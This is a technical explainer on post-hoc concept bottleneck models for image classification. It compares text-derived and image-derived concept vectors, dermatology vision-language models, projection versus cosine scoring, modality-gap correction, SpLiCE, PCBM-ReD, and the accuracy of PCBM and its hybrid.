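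Text embeddings can also be a starting point for training. Ozdemir and colleagues train the text vectors to reproduce CLIP's predictions while staying close to their original values. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, putting very little weight on matching CLIP's predictions gave 37.7% accuracy on the classes used in training. A moderate weight gave 69.9%, close to CLIP's 70.6%, and the explanations still named relevant concepts. Raising the weight a hundredfold brought accuracy to 70.6%, but unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations. If training moves a vector too far from its original phrase, the phrase no longer describes it well.

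### Vision-language models for medicine

A model might learn about blue-whitish veils from medical captions even if it does not from general ones. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered the available biomedical models too weak for this because they were trained on smaller datasets, but hoped that better models would extend concept bottlenecks to specialist fields.

The first major attempt in dermatology was MONET, which Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*. They trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with descriptions from the medical literature. In a rare direct comparison of text and labeled images as sources of concepts, MONET scored concepts more accurately than supervised models trained on existing concept-labeled datasets. The team also used it to build interpretable classifiers.

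*Derm1M* (2025) collected a larger dataset of 403,563 skin images with text from videos, research articles, medical forums and teaching materials, and used it to train a CLIP-style model called DermLIP. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained *MAKE* on the same dataset. CLIP's text encoder cuts off long captions, so they split each description into shorter texts, including one on the disease and one on the visible signs, and matched the image to all of them. The table shows how well each model scores concepts from their names alone. SkinCon covers general signs such as plaques and scales, and Derm7pt covers the melanoma checklist that includes the blue-whitish veil.

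| Model | Training pairs | AUROC on SkinCon | AUROC on Derm7pt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiomedCLIP (general biomedical) | 15 million | 68% | 61% |
| MONET (2023) | 105,550 | 75% | 69% |
| DermLIP (2025) | 403,563 | 77% | 69% |
| MAKE (2025) | 403,563 | 79% | 69% |

Specialist training helps, since MONET beats a model trained on more than 100 times as many biomedical image-text pairs. But on the melanoma checklist, the newer models are no better than MONET, despite being trained on about four times as much data. MONET's larger image encoder may be part of the reason. The extra data may also be less varied than its size suggests. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* that 378,678 of the 423,016 captions they found in Derm1M were exact repeats of others, with one caption appearing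 2,945 times.

An AUROC of 69% means that an image without the sign outscores one with it in almost a third of comparisons, which is weak support for an explanation of a single patient's diagnosis. Photographic artifacts seem to be easier. *Derm1M* used DermLIP to search for rulers, nails, hair and ink markings by name. The ten highest-scoring images for each were accurate, but the paper gives no figure for the rest of the collection. Nicolson and colleagues also found that CAVs detected artifacts much better than clinical signs. Subtle signs still seem hard to detect in an embedding when words replace images.

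Nie, He and colleagues (2025) went beyond dermatology in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, training ConceptCLIP on 23 million captioned images from medical articles. They extracted standard medical terms from each caption and trained the model to match those terms to regions of the image and the whole caption to the whole image. Averaged over skin images, pathology slides, breast ultrasound and chest CT scans, ConceptCLIP scored concepts about 10% better, in relative terms, than BiomedCLIP. They also built concept bottlenecks on several medical models. The ConceptCLIP bottleneck matched or beat conventional networks trained end to end in most settings, while the bottlenecks built on the other models did worse than those networks.

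Researchers already use these scores in larger systems. *DermAgent* (2026) uses MAKE to list signs such as streaks and pigment networks for an AI agent that analyzes skin images. According to Wermelinger and colleagues, the recent skin dataset MILK10k also gets its concept values from an image-text model rather than experts. CAVs trained on such values will reflect the image-text model's mistakes, even though the resulting bank looks like one learned from labeled images.

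### Choosing between images and words

| | Labeled images | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a new concept | about 100 labeled images and a classifier fit | one pass through the text encoder |
| Cost of a new backbone | refitting every vector | re-encoding the words with its text encoder, or fitting one linear map if it has none |
| Coverage | whatever people have labeled, including specialist signs | anything with a name, but weak where training captions say little |
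| Typical error | the vector includes whatever else differs between the two image sets, such as suits in the photographs of CEOs | the vector points toward images that the phrase goes with, even if the named feature is not visible |
| Built-in check | accuracy on example images left out of the fit | none |

For everyday photographs, words take much less effort to collect than labeled images and cover many more concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closer to the accuracy of a linear probe with text concepts than with the 170 labeled Broden concepts on all three tasks, although the text banks were also larger.

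In specialist fields, labeled images and captions both cover concepts incompletely. SkinCon has 48 concepts, but *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) kept only 18 after removing those with almost no annotations. To get around the shortage, Wermelinger and colleagues had a language model extract the 48 concepts from experts' captions, which helped them assemble 20,411 records, about five times as many as SkinCon has. But captions rarely list what is absent, so this method can record a sign as absent when the caption just didn't mention it.

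Their results also suggest that better vectors alone would not be enough to match the performance of image embeddings. A classifier given the 48 concept values directly, without having to detect them in an image, sorted skin conditions into nine groups with an AUROC of 0.856. The same type of classifier reached 0.891 with embeddings from a general image network. Errors in the extracted values may explain some of that gap, but some probably reflects visual information that the 48 words leave out.

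The lack of a built-in check is the easiest weakness of text concepts to fix. Moayeri and colleagues used attribute labels only to test their text vectors. A team could likewise test each heavily weighted concept on a few dozen labeled images from its own task, and drop any concept whose score doesn't separate the images that show it from those that don't.

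## How do projection scores differ from cosine scores?

Concept scores usually start from the dot product f · c, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the image embedding f and the concept vector c. Methods differ in what they divide the dot product by and in whether they score concepts separately or together.

### Four formulas and one example

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the concept bank has two entries, "water" with the vector (2, 0) and "lake" with the vector (1, 1). A photograph of a lake has the embedding f = (3, 4), whose length is 5.

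Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide the dot product by the squared length of the concept vector:

PCBM score = f · c / ‖c‖²

This gives 6/4 = 1.5 for "water" and 7/2 = 3.5 for "lake". The point on the "lake" line closest to f is 3.5 times the "lake" vector.

A CAV also has a boundary, so a second option is the distance from f to that boundary, which is positive on the side of the concept images:

signed distance = (f · c + b) / ‖c‖

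Here b is the constant from the SVM fit. If b is −2 for both concepts, the distances are 2 for "water" and 3.54 for "lake". A text vector has no boundary, so b is zero and the distances are 3 and 4.95.

The cosine divides by both lengths, which leaves only the angle between the vectors:

cosine = f · c / (‖f‖ ‖c‖)

The results are 0.60 for "water" and 0.99 for "lake". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's strength this way and mentions projection and sparse decomposition as alternatives.

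Joint decomposition uses the whole bank at once. It finds coefficients a₁, a₂, … that make the sum a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … as close as possible to f. In the example the match is exact, because −0.5 × (2, 0) + 4 × (1, 1) = (3, 4).

| Score | "water" | "lake" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCBM score | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Signed distance, with b = −2 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Joint coefficient | −0.5 | 4 |

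### Why "water" turns negative

Four copies of the "lake" vector add up to (4, 4), which is right for the second number but one too high for the first. Subtracting half a copy of "water" corrects this. The coefficient −0.5 is therefore the amount of "water" needed once "lake" has been included. It does not mean that the photograph shows no water.

The separate scores don't account for this overlap. "Water" gets 1.5 partly because the photograph's embedding points toward "lake", whose vector is only 45 degrees from that of "water". The same difference exists in statistics between a correlation, which is calculated for one variable alone, and a regression coefficient, which is calculated with the other variables held fixed.

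Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their scores as a projection onto the concept subspace, which is the set of all sums of multiples of the concept vectors. The projection of f is the point in that subspace closest to f. In the example, the subspace is the whole plane, so the projection is f itself, (3, 4). But multiplying each vector by its PCBM score and adding the results gives 1.5 × (2, 0) + 3.5 × (1, 1) = (6.5, 3.5). This differs from the projection because both scores count the direction that "water" and "lake" share.

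In matrix form, let C have one concept vector per row. Then

separate scores = D⁻¹Cf

joint coefficients = (CCᵀ)⁻¹Cf

The matrix CCᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of concept vectors, and D keeps only its diagonal, the squared lengths. The two formulas agree only when every off-diagonal entry of CCᵀ is zero, meaning the concept vectors are all at right angles to each other. A bank with both "dog" and "fur" will not meet this condition.

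As long as no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, a fixed matrix converts the separate scores into joint coefficients, so a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights can make the same predictions from either. However, a person should interpret the scores and weights differently in each case. If the bank has more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, the joint coefficients are not unique, and a method needs another rule to choose among them.

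Another option is to change the vectors until they no longer overlap. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, do this because vision-language models can give similar vectors to concepts such as "baldness" and "male". Their formula, known as Löwdin orthogonalization, is

V* = VS^(−1/2)

where V holds the concept vectors as columns and S = VᵀV holds their dot products. If "water" and "lake" first get length one, the formula turns each of them 22.5 degrees away from the other, which makes them perpendicular. The scores become 1.24 and 4.84, and these do rebuild f exactly. The price is that neither vector still points exactly where its word did, and both can move again when someone adds a concept to the bank. Tokas and colleagues also warn that, with some vision-language models, this step is unnecessary or adds noise.

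### What a linear classifier can absorb

The PCBM score and the signed distance differ only by a factor and a constant for each concept:

signed distance = ‖c‖ × PCBM score + b/‖c‖

The classifier's weights and constants can make up for both. Suppose "water" has a PCBM score of 1.5 and a weight of 2, so it adds 3 to the total for "waterbird". With the signed distance of 2 and a weight of 1, it adds only 2, but raising the constant for "waterbird" by 1 makes up the difference. The totals are then the same for every photograph.

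The README for Yuksekgonul and colleagues' code explains how to build a concept bank but does not give the scoring formula. The code appears to compute the signed distance, including the SVM's constant, instead of the formula in the paper. If so, someone reproducing a PCBM would get different raw scores from the code than from the paper's formula, although an unpenalized classifier could make the same predictions from both.

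A sparsity penalty breaks this equivalence because it increases with the size of the weights. In the example, the penalty on the "water" weight is twice as high with the PCBM score as with the signed distance, for the same effect on the prediction. The PCBM formula therefore favors concepts with short vectors, because their scores are larger and they need smaller weights. For an SVM, a short vector means a wide gap between the two sets of example images, so the formula favors concepts that were easy to separate. The length also depends on a setting of the SVM fit, for which the README's example commands use five values from 0.001 to 10. Dividing each concept's scores by their standard deviation over the training images would remove the effect of vector length.

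Dividing by the length of the image embedding has a different effect, because that length varies between photographs. A second photograph with the embedding (6, 8) has PCBM scores of 3 and 7, twice those of the first, but the same cosines, 0.60 and 0.99. A rule that requires a "water" score above 2 separates the two photographs by PCBM score but not by cosine. A fixed weight cannot restore the difference, because it would have to multiply the first photograph's cosine by 5 and the second's by 10.

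Cosine scores discard the length of an embedding, and whether this matters depends on the backbone. CLIP's training compares images and texts only by cosine, so length plays no part in how well a pair matches. In an ordinary classifier, a longer embedding produces larger differences between the class totals.

If f and c both have length one, the PCBM score, the cosine and the signed distance with b = 0 are equal, because dividing by the lengths changes nothing. In the example, rescaling all three vectors to length one gives 0.60 for "water" and 0.99 for "lake" under each of these formulas. The joint coefficients are −0.20 and 1.13, so the one for "water" is still negative. For normalized CLIP embeddings, projection and cosine therefore give the same scores, and the remaining choice is between separate and joint scores.

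### The offset between images and words in CLIP

A cosine of 0.99 is unrealistic for CLIP. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) write that the cosines between one concept and a dataset's images may typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. A score of 0.25 is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

The main reason is the offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings, called the modality gap. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, compared images and captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that their embeddings form two separate cones. Two images usually had a clearly positive cosine, and so did two captions, but the cosine between an image and a caption was usually closer to zero.

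To see what this does to a concept score, write each embedding as an average plus a deviation, so that f = m_I + f′ for images and c = m_T + c′ for texts. The dot product then has four parts:

f · c = m_I · m_T + m_I · c′ + f′ · m_T + f′ · c′

The term m_I · m_T is the same for every pair, m_I · c′ depends only on the concept, and f′ · m_T depends only on the image. Only f′ · c′ reflects how well this image matches this concept, and it is usually small because two deviations in a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. CLIP's training does little to widen the range of scores, since it rewards higher scores for true pairs than for false ones and does not require any particular value.

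In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between the average image and text embeddings accounted for most of the gap, but that the embeddings also varied around their averages in different ways. They studied six vision-language models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. Some directions were active only for images or only for texts. These directions fully explained the offset, and removing them closed the gap without hurting performance.

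### Centering, standardizing and min-max scaling

Centering subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every concept vector, which leaves only f′ · c′. Bhalla and colleagues estimate the image average on MSCOCO and the text average on their own list of concepts, then rescale every vector to length one. Canizales and colleagues also center both sides. Tokas and colleagues subtract only a text average, computed over a large and varied set of words. This removes the terms that contain m_T but leaves m_I · c′, a constant for each concept, added to f′ · c′. The constant does not affect their results because they use the scores to find the images that best match a single concept.

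Centering makes a limited difference to a trained linear classifier, whose constant can absorb m_I · c′. If the text average comes from the bank itself, subtracting it is the same as subtracting the average of an image's own scores, which a linear classifier can also do. Rescaling the centered images to length one does change what the classifier can use, because each image gets its own factor. With a sparsity penalty, the subtractions can matter too.

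Bringing image and text embeddings closer together does not always improve classification. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) defined the gap vector g as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. They subtracted αg from every image embedding and added αg to every text embedding, then used CLIP to classify images by comparing them with class names. Across ten datasets, a larger α always narrowed the gap, but accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell.

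This may be because the corrected score, before any rescaling, contains the term −α(g · t), where t is the text vector of a class. This term depends on the class but not the image, so it gives some classes an advantage on every image. At α = 0.5, the classes with the largest advantage also tended to receive the most predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 within datasets. Sato and colleagues moved the two averages toward each other, whereas centering moves both to zero, so their result is not direct evidence against centering. A trained bottleneck could also correct for such constants, but ranking the concepts in a single image by their raw scores leaves them uncorrected.

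Standardizing a concept's scores subtracts their average over the training images and divides by their standard deviation, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above average. The same operation can also help align image and text embeddings. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) corrects both the average and the standard deviation of each number in CLIP's text embeddings, because shifting the average alone can leave image and text embeddings with different ranges.

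Bénard and colleagues use min-max scaling, which maps a concept's lowest training score to 0 and its highest to 1. Suppose "water" ranges from 0.18 to 0.26 and "stripes" from 0.12 to 0.20. An image with a cosine of 0.20 for both gets (0.20 − 0.18)/0.08 = 0.25 for "water" and (0.20 − 0.12)/0.08 = 1 for "stripes". The 1 means that this image has the highest "stripes" score in the training set, which can't be seen from its raw scores alone.

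Min-max scaling mostly benefits human readers. Bénard and colleagues classify with gradient-boosted trees, which split each score at a threshold, so rescaling the scores and thresholds together would produce the same splits. The scaling is also sensitive to outliers, since one unusual training image can compress the other images' scores into a small part of the range. A score of 1 does not prove that the concept is present, because the training image with the highest "stripes" score gets a 1 even if none of the training images shows stripes.

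### SpLiCE: a few words per image

Bhalla and colleagues developed SpLiCE to describe any CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. It is a joint decomposition that also requires all coefficients to be nonnegative and most to be zero.

The general-purpose bank contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of images from the internet. The researchers removed sexual and other unsafe captions, near-duplicate concepts, and phrases whose vector was almost the average of their two words' vectors. Because there are 15,000 concept vectors and each embedding has only 512 numbers, many combinations of concepts could rebuild the same image embedding, so SpLiCE needs its rules to select one.

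After centering and rescaling, SpLiCE finds the coefficients w that minimize

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where z is the image embedding, C now holds the concept vectors as columns, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients. A larger λ leaves fewer words. In the experiments, an image typically kept between 5 and 20 of the 15,000.

With λ = 0, SpLiCE gives coefficients of 0 for "water" and 3.5 for "lake" on the raw vectors of the lake example. The best match without negative coefficients is (3.5, 3.5), which is 0.71 away from f. With λ = 1, the "lake" coefficient shrinks to 3 and "water" stays at 0. The misleading −0.5 is gone, but the zero is also easy to misread, because the photograph does show water. SpLiCE leaves the word out because "lake" already covers it.

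Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative coefficients because most concepts have no opposite. The opposite of "day" is "night", but it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would be. They also found that the vectors for opposite words did not point in opposite directions. When they allowed negative coefficients, the sum came slightly closer to the original embedding, but the selected words matched human captions less well. Centering improved the match to both the captions and the embedding, as well as classification accuracy.

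A decomposition like this assumes that CLIP combines concepts by adding them. To test this, the researchers placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and found the weighted sum of their separate embeddings that best matched the composite's embedding. The weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average. The cosine between the weighted sum and the composite's embedding was about 0.76, so addition is a reasonable approximation but far from exact.

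SpLiCE's sums of words preserved most of CLIP's classification accuracy. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, CLIP's accuracy at classifying gender from class names was 98% with the original embeddings and 97% with SpLiCE's. For recognizing glasses, it was 91% and 88%. But SpLiCE's embeddings were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is non-semantic, such as camera angle, but their ImageNet results show that some of it is semantic. One or two words rarely identify an animal species, and accuracy rose substantially when they added the class names to the bank. However, adding them also means that an explanation can include the label it is meant to explain.

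SpLiCE can summarize a dataset without a classifier by averaging the decompositions of many images. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". The researchers checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, the concept "lilac flowers" stood out, and nearly half of the validation images contained purple flowers.

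### PCBM-ReD: decomposition as a bottleneck

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) built PCBM-ReD, a five-step post-hoc concept bottleneck based on sparse decomposition. It also takes its concepts from the backbone instead of a general list of words.

1. Find directions. A sparse autoencoder learns which directions CLIP's image encoder uses for the training images. These have no names yet.
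2. Name them. For each direction, a multimodal language model describes the images that activate it most. A second language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates them, with low ratings for anything invisible, unhelpful or likely to be a shortcut. In an example for bird species, "white bellies" gets 8 out of 10 and "aquatic environment" gets 3.
3. Select a bank. An algorithm adds one concept at a time, each time choosing the text vector that most improves the reconstruction of a sample of image embeddings. It skips any vector that is a combination of those already in the bank. This step uses the true projection, with the matrix inverse that PCBM scores leave out.
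4. Decompose each image. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the concept that best matches the embedding, then the one that best matches what is left over, and recomputes all the coefficients after each choice. It stops at a fixed number of concepts.
5. Train the classifier. The method discards whatever the chosen concepts could not rebuild and trains a linear layer on the rebuilt embedding.

In the lake example, matching pursuit picks "lake" first, with a coefficient of 3.5. If allowed a second concept, it adds "water" and recomputes both coefficients, giving −0.5 and 4. Gong and colleagues do not require positive coefficients, so the sign problem that SpLiCE avoids can return.

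The last step still counts as a concept bottleneck because of how the sum works out. If the rebuilt embedding is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, the total for a class with weight vector v is

w₁(v · c₁) + w₂(v · c₂) + … + constant

The coefficients w₁, w₂, … are the concept scores, and v · c₁, v · c₂, … are the concept weights. A PCBM has sparse weights, so each class depends on few concepts. PCBM-ReD has sparse scores instead, so each image has few active concepts, but every concept can have a nonzero weight for every class.

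Gong and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with a large CLIP backbone, ViT-L/14. The last column shows LaBo, which takes its concepts from a language model.

| Dataset | Linear probe | PCBM-ReD | LaBo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (objects) | 83.90% | 84.48% | 83.97% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 98.10% | 98.05% | 97.75% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 87.48% | 87.27% | 86.04% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 93.17% | 93.16% | 92.45% |
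| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 64.03% | 62.95% | 61.42% |
| Flower-102 (flower species) | 99.45% | 99.39% | 99.35% |
| CUB (bird species) | 84.54% | 84.80% | 81.90% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 90.67% | 90.38% | 90.11% |
| DTD (textures) | 81.68% | 81.44% | 77.30% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 83.18% | 81.39% | 81.39% |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 94.98% | 93.31% | 91.22% |
| Average | 87.38% | 86.97% | 85.72% |

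On average, PCBM-ReD's accuracy is 0.41 percentage points lower than the linear probe's. The largest losses are on skin lesions and satellite images, and Gong and colleagues suggest that general language models may lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumors precisely. With CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, PCBM-ReD averaged 76.88% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, compared with 77.01% for the linear probe and 68.04% for PCBM. PCBM-ReD differs from PCBM in both its concepts and its scores, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the scoring method.

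In an ablation on the same three datasets, decomposition gave clearly higher accuracy than CLIP similarity scores. The reason is uncertain, because a linear classifier can recover the projection onto the same concepts from the similarity scores. Part of the advantage may come from easier training. Similarity scores fall in a narrow range, while PCBM-ReD trains on a rebuilt embedding and starts from CLIP's own text vectors for the class names. With those starting weights, average accuracy is 69.73% before any training on labels, against 69.69% for CLIP itself.

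The design should produce high accuracy, since a good reconstruction of the embedding supports nearly the same classifier as the original, but accuracy doesn't show whether the concept names fit. In a study, 39 volunteers mostly agreed that the concepts were visually identifiable, and PCBM-ReD's explanations scored higher than those based on a language model's general knowledge of each class. Some of the published examples are less convincing. One of the top concepts for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier is a dark brown creature with black and white stripes. One for a passion flower is "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which contains the scientific name of the class.

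## How is the classifier on the scores trained, and how much accuracy is lost?

Once every training image has its concept scores, fitting the classifier is an ordinary classification problem with few inputs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a sparse linear layer, although their definition of a PCBM would also allow a decision tree.

### The training objective

For each class k, the linear layer multiplies the concept scores pᵢ by that class's concept weights and adds a constant:

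s_k = Σᵢ w_kᵢ pᵢ + b_k

The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities by dividing exp(s_k) by the sum of the exponentials of all the class totals. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If "waterbird" has a total of 2 and "landbird" a total of 0, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the bird is a waterbird and 2.13 if it is a landbird.

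Training chooses the weights and constants that minimize

average cross-entropy + λ/(N_c K) × [α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²]

where N_c is the number of concepts, K is the number of classes, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of their squares. This combination of penalties is known as an elastic net. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the mixing parameter α to 0.99 in all their experiments, so the penalty is almost entirely the first term. The backbone and the concept bank stay fixed. Training therefore cannot move the vector for "stripes" toward something that would separate the classes better.

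The first penalty rises by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight is. If a concept reduces the loss by less than this amount, its weight stays at exactly zero. The second penalty is close to zero for small weights, so it rarely produces zeros, but it is lower when similar concepts share weight. Suppose "water" and "lake" had identical scores, so that weights of 2 and 0 gave the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1. The combined penalty before multiplying by λ would be 2.02 in the first case and 2.00 in the second. Because this gap is so small, slight differences between the training images can determine which of two overlapping concepts gets most of the weight, so a weight of zero for "lake" doesn't show that lakes are irrelevant to the class.

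The constant λ determines how many concepts the classifier uses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned it on images held out from training, and their README warns that balancing it against sparsity can be tedious. They also published inconsistent settings. For CIFAR-10, they give two values of λ/(N_c K), one 200 times the other. For the birds, the paper's setting works out to about 0.0000004, while the README's example command uses 0.0002. Anyone repeating the experiments will probably have to search for λ again.

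### The whole model is one linear map

Since each concept score is a dot product divided by a constant, the concepts can be multiplied out of the formula. Substituting pᵢ = f · cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖² into the total for class k gives

s_k = v_k · f + b_k, with v_k = Σᵢ (w_kᵢ/‖cᵢ‖²) cᵢ

Every class therefore has a single direction v_k in embedding space, which is a weighted sum of the concept vectors. In the lake example, "water" was (2, 0), "lake" was (1, 1) and the photograph's embedding was (3, 4), which gave PCBM scores of 1.5 and 3.5. Suppose "waterbird" has a weight of 2 for "water", a weight of 1 for "lake" and a constant of zero. Its total is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3.5 = 6.5. Its class direction is (2/4)(2, 0) + (1/2)(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), and the dot product of that direction with (3, 4) is also 6.5.

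In matrix form, the totals are Vf + b, where V = WD⁻¹C. As before, C has one concept vector per row and D contains their squared lengths, while W contains the concept weights. A linear probe has the same form, but its V can be any matrix. A PCBM is a linear probe in which each row of V, the direction for one class, must be a linear combination of the concept vectors. The rank of V, the number of linearly independent rows, therefore cannot exceed the number of concepts or the number of classes. A PCBM can't fit the training images better than the best unrestricted probe, though the restriction may occasionally help on new images.

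The accuracy lost by restricting the classifier to concept scores depends on the task. Telling benign from malignant lesions takes only one direction, so eight dermatology vectors may be enough if some combination of them approximates that direction. Separating 100 classes can take up to 99 independent directions. The 170 Broden concepts can supply that many, but they span at most 170 of the 1,024 dimensions of CLIP's ResNet-50 embedding, and the distinctions between similar classes may lie mostly outside that subspace.

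If the bank contains as many independent vectors as the embedding has dimensions, a concept layer trained without a penalty can reproduce any linear probe. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that this holds even for random vectors.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this collapse of two linear stages into one the "linearity problem" and argue that it makes the concept layer mathematically redundant. This is true for large concept banks with weak sparsity penalties, but with only eight concepts or a strong penalty, the choice of concepts still limits what the classifier can do. To avoid the collapse, they compute the concept scores with a small nonlinear network, so the two stages no longer reduce to a single matrix. The network learns to reproduce standardized similarity scores from a vision-language model.

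### PCBM-h: adding the embedding back

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the hybrid, PCBM-h, in two stages.

1. Fit the PCBM as above, then freeze its concept weights and constants.
2. Fit a second linear layer, the residual predictor, directly on the embedding. Its totals are added to those of the PCBM, and training minimizes the cross-entropy of the sum.

The prediction comes from

(Vf + b) + (Rf + r) = (V + R)f + (b + r)

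where R and r are the weights and constants of the residual predictor. Nothing limits the rank of R. For any linear probe with matrix U, choosing R = U − V makes the hybrid's matrix equal to U, and r can adjust the constants in the same way. The hybrid can therefore match every linear probe on the same embedding, whatever the concept bank contains. If stage 2 had no penalty and ran until it found the best fit, the bank would have no effect on the final predictions at all.

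In practice the concept model has some effect on the hybrid, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues penalize the squared size of R and train it for only ten epochs, or passes through the data. Since R = U − V, this penalizes the squared distance between the hybrid's matrix U and the concept model's matrix V, so the hybrid is a linear probe that training pulls toward the PCBM.

Because the concept weights are frozen in stage 1, removing the residual gives back the original PCBM exactly, which lets a user compare predictions with and without the residual. But freezing also gives the hybrid the same concept weights as the PCBM, even when the finished model uses the concepts differently.

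Suppose the best linear probe for "waterbird" has the direction (0, 2), while the concept part still has (1.5, 0.5). The residual can supply the difference, (−1.5, 1.5). For the lake photograph, the concept part contributes 6.5 and the residual 1.5, for the probe's total of 8. The explanation still lists "water" with a weight of 2. But moving the embedding along the "water" vector, (2, 0), no longer changes the total, because the residual cancels the change in the concept part. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect of a concept may differ in the hybrid, and PCBM-h has no constraint to prevent this.

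### Accuracy on six datasets

The table shows the results that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023. The original model is a linear probe for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, and the network's own classifier for CUB and HAM10000. For the last two columns, the concept vectors come from ConceptNet phrases encoded with CLIP's text encoder instead of from labeled images.

| Dataset and measure | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h | PCBM, text concepts | PCBM-h, text concepts |
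| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| CUB (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | – | – |
| HAM10000 (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | – | – |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | – | – |

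Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above those that do not, averaged over the 20 objects.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the PCBM as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is fair for COCO-Stuff, CUB and HAM10000, where the PCBM loses less than three points, but generous for CIFAR-10 and ISIC. On CIFAR-10, the error rate doubles from 11.2% to 22.3%. On ISIC, the share of benign and malignant pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order rises from 18% to 26%. The eight dermatology concepts were thus nearly sufficient on HAM10000, the dataset that the backbone was trained on, but clearly less so on ISIC.

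The ResNet-18 backbone identified only 61.2% of the birds correctly, whereas the standard network in the earlier study by Koh and colleagues identified 82.5%. Because the backbone was weak, the 2.4-point loss doesn't show that the 112 concepts could support a strong classifier.

PCBM-h comes within about two points of the original model's accuracy on every dataset, as expected, because it can represent any linear probe. The ISIC figure is unreliable, however, because its standard error over ten training runs is 0.056, almost as large as PCBM-h's apparent gain of 0.065 over the PCBM.

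Text concepts closed roughly half of the accuracy gap between the PCBM and the original model on each of the three datasets where they were tested. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.600. The larger text banks explain part of the gain, but on CIFAR-10 the bank grew only from 170 concepts to 206. The choice of concepts probably mattered more there, since the ConceptNet phrases were linked to the ten classes and some, such as "canine", are nearly synonyms for a class name.

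### How much of the hybrid's answer comes from concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether the residual changes predictions only when the concepts fail, which would leave most explanations intact. They compared the predictions of PCBM and PCBM-h on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 labeled concepts, and grouped images by the PCBM's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen class. When confidence was high, the PCBM was usually right and the two models usually agreed. The residual changed predictions mostly when confidence was low and the PCBM was likely to be wrong. It also changed the confidence less when the PCBM was more certain.

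The paper says in some places that the residual only fixes mistakes and in others that it mostly fixes them. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because the stronger one would require that the residual never spoiled a correct prediction among thousands of test images.

On CIFAR-100, adding the residual part raised accuracy from 52% to 68%. The concept scores therefore cannot explain at least 16 of every 68 correct answers, or nearly a quarter, because the concept part alone would have chosen another class. This minimum is about 11% for CIFAR-10 and about 13% for CIFAR-100 with text concepts.

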